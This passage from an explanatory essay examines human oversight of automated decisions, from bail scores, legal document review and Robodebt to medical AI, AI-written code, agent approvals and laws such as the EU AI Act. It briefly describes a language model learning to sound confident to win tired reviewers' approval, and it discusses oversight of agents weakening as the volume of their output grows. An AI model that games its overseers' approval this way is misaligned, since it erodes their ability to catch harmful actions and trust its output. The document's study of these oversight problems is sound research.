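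### Judges who override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied bail decisions in one American city from October 2016 onwards. Some judges release more people than others, and defendants are assigned to judges partly by chance. This let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and compare each judge's overrides with the algorithm's choices.

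When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. There was some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm did not have, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and overreacted less to striking events.

People did better than the program in Dane County, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and her colleagues held the number of releases fixed and tested whether the judge or the algorithm picked better people to release. In Dane County the PSA's recommendations were also harsher overall, and that alone would worsen its results. Only about 5% of the defendants were linked to a new violent crime, so most people given cash bail for fear of violence would not have committed any. A commissioner who never demanded bail would make few mistakes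 by this count. A score can therefore rank people quite well and still lead to poor recommendations because somebody set its cutoff too low.

The studies also differ in what the judges were trying to do. Virginia's judges were partly assessing blame, which bail judges are not supposed to do. Judges also think about their careers. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little, so voters' attention seems to have made judges follow the advice more often without making their decisions more accurate.

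### Lawyers who train the program

In American lawsuits, each side usually has to give the other the relevant documents it holds. A large company may have millions of emails, and lawyers can spend more time reading them than arguing the case. *Technology-assisted review* lets lawyers avoid reading most of them.

Suppose a company has a million documents. Lawyers read a sample and label each one relevant or irrelevant. The program learns which words and other features go with each label, then ranks the rest. The lawyers label another batch, often from near the top of the ranking or from documents the program finds hard to classify. The program uses the new labels to rank everything again, and the process repeats until further batches turn up little new.

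At that point the lawyers might have found 20,000 relevant documents and set 940,000 aside unread. To see what they have missed, they read a random sample of 2,400 from the discarded pile. If 12 turn out to be relevant, that is 0.5%, which suggests about 4,700 in the whole pile. The review has then found

20,000 / (20,000 + 4,700) ≈ 81%

of the relevant documents. Twelve is a small number to extrapolate from, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. If that is too low, the lawyers can go back and train the program further.

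In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack compared this approach with people reading documents one by one. They used data from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, for documents relevant to five mock legal requests. These were the average results:

| | Software-assisted teams | Manual reviewers |
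|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found (*recall*) | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Share of selected documents that were relevant (*precision*) | 84.7% | 31.7% |

People on the software-assisted teams had to look at only 1.9% of the documents on average, and this reduction in work is the strongest part of the result.

The difference in recall is less certain. On two of the five requests, the manual reviewers found more of the relevant documents than the software-assisted teams did. Their average was low mainly because they found only 25% and 37% on two others. Grossman and Cormack had also chosen the results of two very successful teams, one of them Cormack's own. They claimed only that some software-assisted reviews can beat manual review, but people who sold the software sometimes claimed more.

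Another objection is that the answer key may have favoured the software-assisted teams. Manual reviewers labelled the sampled documents first, and the teams could expose the reviewers' mistakes by appealing to a senior lawyer. The teams could also discuss with that lawyer, during the exercise, what counted as relevant. William Webber reanalysed the data later that year and found that the manual reviewers varied greatly in reliability. The best were about as reliable as the software-assisted teams, so closer supervision of the others might have removed much of the difference between manual and software-assisted review.

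Courts required the software to be good enough for its cost, even if it was no better than people. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a dispute involving about three million emails, the American judge Andrew Peck approved its use. The company agreed to show the other side the documents it used to train the program, except confidential legal ones, and how each had been labelled. If the other side thought the lawyers were marking awkward emails "irrelevant", it could object before the program repeated the mistake on many more emails.

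The final sample measures how many documents were missed more than how important they were. An email arranging lunch with a supplier and an email admitting fraud each count as one missed document. If the fraud email uses a private code word, the program may rank it near the bottom, and a sample of 2,400 from nearly a million will almost certainly not include it. Lawyers therefore still search by name and date, and follow up odd remarks they notice while reading.

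### Robodebt

Australia's unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. For many years, the welfare agency had compared the earnings people reported with the tax office's records of their annual income. If the figures did not match, an official investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. In 2015 the government began to automate this work under a scheme the public came to call Robodebt.

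The program divided the tax office's figure for a person's annual income by 26, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

She earned nothing while on benefits, so she was entitled to the full A$500 each time. But her income for the year was 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, and an average makes that A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been

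500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The program therefore calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with a steady wage, but people on unemployment benefits are the least likely to have one.

An official with her payslips would have seen the mistake in a minute. The new scheme largely removed officials from the checking and instead sent the woman a letter asking her to explain the difference online. She might have to find payslips from a job she had left five years earlier, at a firm that no longer existed. If she did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the program used the average and claimed the debt. At its height, the automated scheme produced about 20,000 such cases a week, about as many as checking by hand had produced in a year.

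This looks like level 7 on the ten-level scale, since the program acted and then informed somebody. But it informed the accused, while the officials in charge saw very little of any particular case.

Some people got their debts cancelled. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. A decision at that level did not bind the agency in other cases. The tribunal also did not publish the ruling, so other people who received letters were unlikely to hear of it.

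In November 2019 the government admitted in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds. A judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. It described dishonesty and collusion to keep the legal problem from coming to light, and it referred some individuals for possible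 civil or criminal action.

### Who could put a mistake right

Document review gave people the best chance to correct errors. Lawyers could read an email and see at once whether the program had misclassified it. Their correction improved the ranking of every similar email, and the final sample let them estimate what they had still missed. They had the knowledge to spot an error and the power to fix it, as Sterz and colleagues require. They also had a reason to be careful, because the other side was looking for mistakes.

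Judges with risk scores have just as much power over each decision, but they learn much less from the results. A judge may read in the newspaper that a released defendant robbed a shop, but no event reveals that a jailed defendant would have come to court and harmed nobody. A judge could keep making that second mistake for twenty years and grow more confident. The results for the better 10% of judges in Angelova and her colleagues' study suggest that some judges do improve on the risk score, but a judge cannot easily know whether they are in that group. Courts could at least tell judges how their overrides turned out when the outcome is visible.

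The woman in the example knew when she had lost her job but could not stop Robodebt, and the agency, which could have stopped it, had given up looking at payslips. An appeal could cancel her debt without changing the formula for everybody else. The agency could have used the lawyers' method of random sampling and asked employers for the payslips behind a few hundred of the new debts before sending any letters. That would have exposed the faulty arithmetic within weeks. But officials had already carried on after a legal warning, and they might not have wanted to know the result.

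## People working with language models and AI agents, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on a *large language model*, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. At first, people mostly read each answer and decided what to do with it. Within a few years many programmers were using *agents*, which use the same models but carry out a long series of steps by themselves, such as finding a fault, rewriting the code and running the tests.

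### Better than people, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, so the results could be used to test for both augmentation and complementarity.

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and her colleagues converted each result into an effect size:

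*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a test where it is 10 points, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64, or 6.4 points on that test. But they fell short of whichever partner was better alone by 0.23, or 2.3 points, so somebody who cared only about the score should have let the better partner work alone.

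Results differed greatly between types of task. In *decision tasks*, where people chose from a fixed set of answers, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27. In *creation tasks*, such as writing text or making an image, they did better by 0.19. This gain is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and a machine. Someone writing a leaflet about a new clinic can decide what patients need to know and leave the standard paragraphs to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, both partners answered the whole question and the person then chose between the answers.

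It also mattered which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows this with the same design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

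Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Simple arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. If the person's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated and there are only two possible answers, the person will be right in about 31% of their disagreements over hotel reviews and about 61% of those over birds. Sticking to one's own answer therefore hurts with the reviews but helps with the birds, even for someone who is bad at judging when the AI is right.

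Most of the AI in those experiments is now old, and little of it could write. The same three researchers have since published a second meta-analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
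|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

More capable AI has not closed the gap. The second row is less certain than the first, since only 171 of the new effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more, but the researchers warn that both could make similar mistakes.

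Pairs did better when they divided the work. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with divided work. The newer finding is still only an association, because such experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

### What happened when doctors got help

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

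The doctors had no training in prompting the model, whereas the researchers had carefully written the prompts it received when it worked alone. The cases were also tidy summaries, which somebody can write only after examining a real patient. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score of 92% is out of date. The doctors' 76% is more interesting, because it shows how little of a machine's ability may reach the person using it.

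Trials in cancer screening have gone better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard screening or screening in which a program first rated the risk. One radiologist then read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. Sánchez reports that screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which may be ones the radiologists had missed, were no more common with the program.

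The Swedish program mainly allocated the radiologists' time, so nobody had to choose between two complete diagnoses. This fits the finding about dividing the work. The trial had no group in which the program read alone, so it shows an improvement on usual practice but does not establish complementarity. It also did not measure whether fewer women died.

### A heart-sound aid that gradually failed

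The AI in these trials worked about as well as expected. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI malfunctions. They asked 48 people to listen to 40 recorded heartbeats and classify each as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

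An aid gave its own verdict on each recording. The researchers told the participants that it had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had written its verdicts themselves and made them less accurate with each block of ten recordings. The aid was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, then 50%, and it was always wrong in the last. In the last block, the researchers also showed a picture of a heartbeat that didn't match the one playing, as an extra clue that something was broken.

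The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the aid's answer, and these first answers did not get significantly worse as the aid failed. So the heartbeats had not become much harder to judge, and the participants were giving up correct answers to follow the failing aid.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 said unprompted that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers mentioned changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The early decline was hard to see. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. She will disagree with an aid that is right 90% of the time on two or three recordings out of ten, and with one that is right 60% of the time on four or five. A couple of extra disagreements could easily be chance. In the last block she should disagree on eight out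 of ten, so failing to notice the decline by then is harder to excuse.

Deciding before seeing the machine's advice did not help people in the study by Schlicker and colleagues. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected deciding first to protect people. This was reasonable, since Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found in 2021 that making people think before they see a machine's advice can reduce overreliance. Each group had only 24 people, so I would not conclude that deciding first does harm, but a hospital should not count on it as a safeguard.

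One possible explanation, which Schlicker and colleagues offer only tentatively, is that the participants blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the aid. Someone who has heard that a machine is 96% accurate, and finds it disagreeing with her more and more, may reasonably conclude that she is the one making mistakes.

In the first block, the aid alone was right 90% of the time and participants using it were right 81% of the time, so their involvement lowered the score. This supports a different complaint, that a human reviewer can make a good system worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the critics' argument that this can happen because doctors often reject correct advice in favour of their first impressions.

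In a rough comparison of the two blocks, the participants lowered the score by about 9 points when the aid was working and raised it by 58 when it was completely broken. If those were the only two conditions, keeping a person in the loop would raise the average score only if the aid was broken in more than about one case in eight. No hospital would knowingly use an aid that failed that often, and it would do much better to find the fault and switch the aid off, since the doctors were more accurate without it.

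Individual doctors would struggle to make that discovery, because each sees only a few cases and may not learn the right answers for months. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers watch for unusual patterns across all patients. A hospital could also run fifty old recordings with known diagnoses through the aid every Monday. If the aid usually gets 48 right and this week gets 30, the hospital has evidence of a problem even if nobody noticed one at the bedside.

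The experiment left out much that matters in a clinic. There was no patient to examine, and the aid went from good to useless in 40 recordings. A real doctor would have had more clues but would also have been busier and more tired.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Bainbridge warned that people who leave a job to a machine get worse at doing it themselves. Colonoscopy has become the main test of this warning in medicine. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. A program can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious, and in several randomised trials doctors found more adenomas with it than without.

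In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found fewer adenomas in unassisted colonoscopies after getting used to working with an AI program. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the program was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. If the program caused this decline, patients examined without it were worse off than before its introduction.

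But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the program, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between those periods. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further study.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the program, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

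| | Before | With the program | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. As a group, they still found growths more often after it was removed than before it arrived, mostly because the three who had found growths least often at the start were doing a smaller share of the examinations (56 of 476, down from 299 of 678). Once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors, almost none of this improvement remains. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

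This is somewhat reassuring, but the Norwegian trial could have missed a decline. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible results includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also ignored growths under 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing them. These growths are the easiest to miss, and they accounted for much of the program's benefit in an earlier trial. Together, the two studies do not settle whether the skill fades, and neither followed doctors who had learned the job with the program from the start.

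### More code than anybody can read

A group led by Davy van de Sande lists four things a doctor needs to oversee AI. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on their work, these are knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it, a practical way to intervene, and time. Sterz and colleagues had treated time as part of their other conditions. In software, time has become a separate problem because agents can write code much faster than people can read it.

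Programmers normally submit a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the change takes effect. Suppose a team submits 20 changes a day and has time to read 20 carefully. If agents raise the number to 60, the team can skim them all, read a third of them carefully, or have another program read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

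The company met its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues whose use had not changed over the same months, and cautiously attributed an increase of about 46% to AI. They also checked whether people were gaming the target, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but found that the typical code change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

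Reading did not keep up. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later about 310. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer was handling twice as many changes, and the changes were longer, so reading everything would have meant reading about three and a half times as much code.

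Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The company's records don't show whether these reviewers read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or rushed because they had more reviews to do.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, because a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may work until somebody has to change it. He and colleagues accept that their measures would miss such problems. They also chose a company that suited AI unusually well, with many new projects and no limit on spending.

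AI code review helps only if it catches mistakes that the AI author made. If the same kind of model writes and reviews a change, the author and reviewer may miss the same things, as the partners in the hundred scans sometimes did.

Automated code review still takes people's time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is itself a form of reviewing. The results did not support the claim that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review, and some developers may have adopted it because they were already overwhelmed.

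*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. By contrast, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

### The overseer's side of the problem

Code reviewers at least see a finished change, while someone supervising an agent as it works may have to approve individual steps. For example, a developer might ask an agent to tidy up a database. The agent asks permission to open a file, then to rename a column, then to run a test. After fifty harmless requests, she clicks "approve" almost without looking, so she could miss that the next request would delete the customers' addresses.

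Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current designs encourage people to hand over work they are supposed to oversee, and sum up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". For example, a developer who has an agent tidy her database is also supposed to guard against harm the agent might do. The agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than she can read. As she leaves more of the work to it, she gets less practice at the work she is meant to judge.

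Language models add a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider, because companies often train them on people's reactions. If a tired developer approves whatever sounds confident, and the company counts her approval as a success, the next version may learn to sound more confident. That would make it even harder to supervise, though nobody intended this.

Their remedies go beyond telling people to concentrate:

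- The agent stops before a consequential action and offers alternatives, instead of a single plan to accept or reject.
- It finishes a sensible unit of work and presents the related changes together, which means fewer interruptions.
- The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and gives people a break or retraining if they don't.
- People regularly do some of the work without AI.
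- Somebody who gains from a quick approval does not do the approving.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's. The heart-sound study, which appeared three months later, is a reason to expect less from this practice. Planted errors look more promising, because they test reviewers' alertness without relying on the reviewers' own opinion of it. Most of the participants would have failed such a test without knowing it. But an employer could use the results to punish people, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

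Their evidence is weaker than their slogan suggests. Some of it comes from people's own accounts of losing concentration, and some from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These people were using AI to do a task rather than checking an agent's work, and a brain measurement does not show that they would miss a dangerous command. The Norwegian doctors kept most of their skill, as far as anybody could measure. The argument about volume is much stronger, because it would hold even if nobody's abilities declined.

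Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, arguing that an agent acts rather than giving people pages to read. They also respond to the objection that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

I think a better reply is that people do not need to watch every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer jobs. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky an action is and whether anybody can undo it. The agent in the example could then rename columns freely, because the developer can change the names back, but it would need her approval before deleting the addresses. She would get one request instead of fifty-one,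 so she would probably read it.

Mitchell and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they also want limits that save people's attention for the decisions that need it. Under the Singapore proposal, agents that have proved reliable need fewer approvals, which is sensible in the same way as giving a good employee more freedom. But the heart-sound aid was also reliable at first, and people kept following it after it had failed. An agent's good record is also weak evidence of reliability if the people compiling it were approving everything.

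Employers could deal with part of this by random sampling, as lawyers do with the emails they set aside. Somebody would examine 200 of last month's unreviewed actions carefully and with no deadline, and if more than a few were harmful, the employer would let the agent do less without approval. A sample of this size would still probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 actions, so irreversible actions would need approval however good the record looked.

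### Who reads the code of AI research

AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so agents can also speed up the development of better agents. If people stop reading that code, they may no longer understand how the next systems work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for signs of this in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI. Among pull requests without such traces, about 80% had a formal review by a person other than the author, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

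That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from a group the paper tracks separately and calls "fleet operators". But the rate for that group was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of the difference may come from how these people already worked.

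Public code is also an incomplete guide, because leading companies keep their most important research private. A review shows that somebody looked at the code, but not whether they understood it or who decided that the experiment was worth running.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In chess, people's contribution to choosing moves shrank until it was hard to detect. Mathematics is a useful comparison because a proof, like a chess move, can be right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks.

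In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its programs had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later the company announced that a version of its language model Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 contest. This version worked from the problems in ordinary English, so people didn't have to translate them, and it finished within the four and a half hours that contestants get.

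A separate program can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a mathematician does not have to trust the AI or spend months looking for a gap. The doctors with the heart-sound aid had no such check, and they failed because they could not tell which of the answers was right.

A proof checker does not remove the need to state the problem correctly. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose somebody writes this in a formal language but forgets to exclude zero. A program could then disprove the formal statement in under a second, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker would confirm every step. A person who knew what Fermat meant would see at once that the program had answered the wrong question, but the same mistake in an unfamiliar ten-page definition could be hard to spot.

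The human share of finding and checking proofs can shrink as it did in chess, but mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving. Chess players had no equivalent task, because the rules define winning. This work may not stay with people. A program can propose thousands of statements and rank them by how interesting they look, and a busy mathematician might start looking only at the top ten. The ranking would then limit her choice, even though she still made the final decision.

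## Laws that require a human decision, and how to make them work

Under Robodebt, the government claimed debts that no official had checked, and one remedy is a law that requires a person to check. The idea predates Robodebt. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. More recent rules cover prison sentences, loans, dismissals and medical bills. They all require a person to take part in the decision, but they differ in what that person has to do.

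### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores. The judge sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

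Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not challenge a calculation he could not see. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the judges upheld the sentence but restricted how courts may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to lock somebody up or for how long. It also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and any report containing a score must carry five cautions:

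- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the facts.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet checked the program against Wisconsin's own population.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

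These are good reasons for doubt, but a judge looking at a score of 8 still can't tell whether to treat it as a 7 or a 3. Skitka's students did not reliably do better when the researchers told them to verify every prompt, even though they, unlike the judge, had gauges to check.

The requirement for independent reasons is stricter but still easy to satisfy, because most people facing prison have a serious charge or a criminal record that a judge can cite. The trial judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight, although he had told Loomis at sentencing that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge may have been right about his own reasoning, but he had no way to check. An experiment like Dane County's can show whether scores change decisions across hundreds of cases,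 but not whether a score changed a particular sentence.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin joined the decision but wrote separately that a judge who considers a tool like COMPAS must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also complained that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked.

### When the score is already the decision

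Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

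The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a company can have an employee press the last button. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the details secret and said that the lenders made the decisions. The lenders generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached a score, so she could not get a full explanation from anyone.

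The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges reasoned that if the law treated the score as mere preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another decide on the loan. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

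The Wisconsin court looked at the reasons one judge gave, while the CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with low scores. The CJEU's test is harder to pass by reciting a standard phrase. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. It is unclear whether the score would still count as the decision if a different court found that banks refused only 60% of low scorers. Even agreement with the score in 97 cases out of 100 doesn't prove that a bank's staff click "refuse" without looking, because staff who study every file could agree with it just as often.

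The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22. According to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that emerged among the member states' governments appears to have dropped those changes.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the person's working conditions more directly. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, mark exams or assess claims for benefits.

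Article 14 requires companies to build these systems so that the overseer can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

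The Act's requirements are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues listed, and go much further than a warning on a report. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest requirement, because explaining the bias to Skitka's students only partly helped. The Act also sets no minimum time per case. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to carry out the oversight or who should do it. Her example is the contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its model's answers, several of whom reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

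These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus delayed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

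For one kind of system, the Act requires two people. If software picks somebody out at a distance by their face or another bodily feature, the organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be fooled by

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of them. If the second person sees the first signature and just adds another, the figure stays at 30%, so the word "separately" is important. Even two people working apart will probably do worse than 9%, because a false match tends to be somebody who really does look like the suspect, and the same faces will fool both. The Act also lets EU or national law drop the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are the fields where a false match can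 do the most harm.

### A sacking in California and a refusal in Arizona

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on software that helps employers discipline or dismiss people. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. According to HR Dive, he thought it would have required businesses to give notice even when they used harmless tools. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the old bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, which the new one leaves out. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce still opposed the new bill because of the compliance costs and possible penalties.

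From 1 July 2027, *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the result. If that person can't, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the result. The employee must receive a notice naming somebody to contact, and can request a description of their own data that the software used.

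The law's weak point is what it counts as corroboration. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded only 60 parcels an hour. Her manager opens the scanner records, sees 60, and confirms the recommendation. The law appears to allow this, because the reviewer may use the same data the program used. But if the scanner misses every third parcel, she really handled 90 an hour, and the manager has confirmed a wrong figure. The law lists better sources, including personnel files and interviews with witnesses, but does not require the manager to use any of them.

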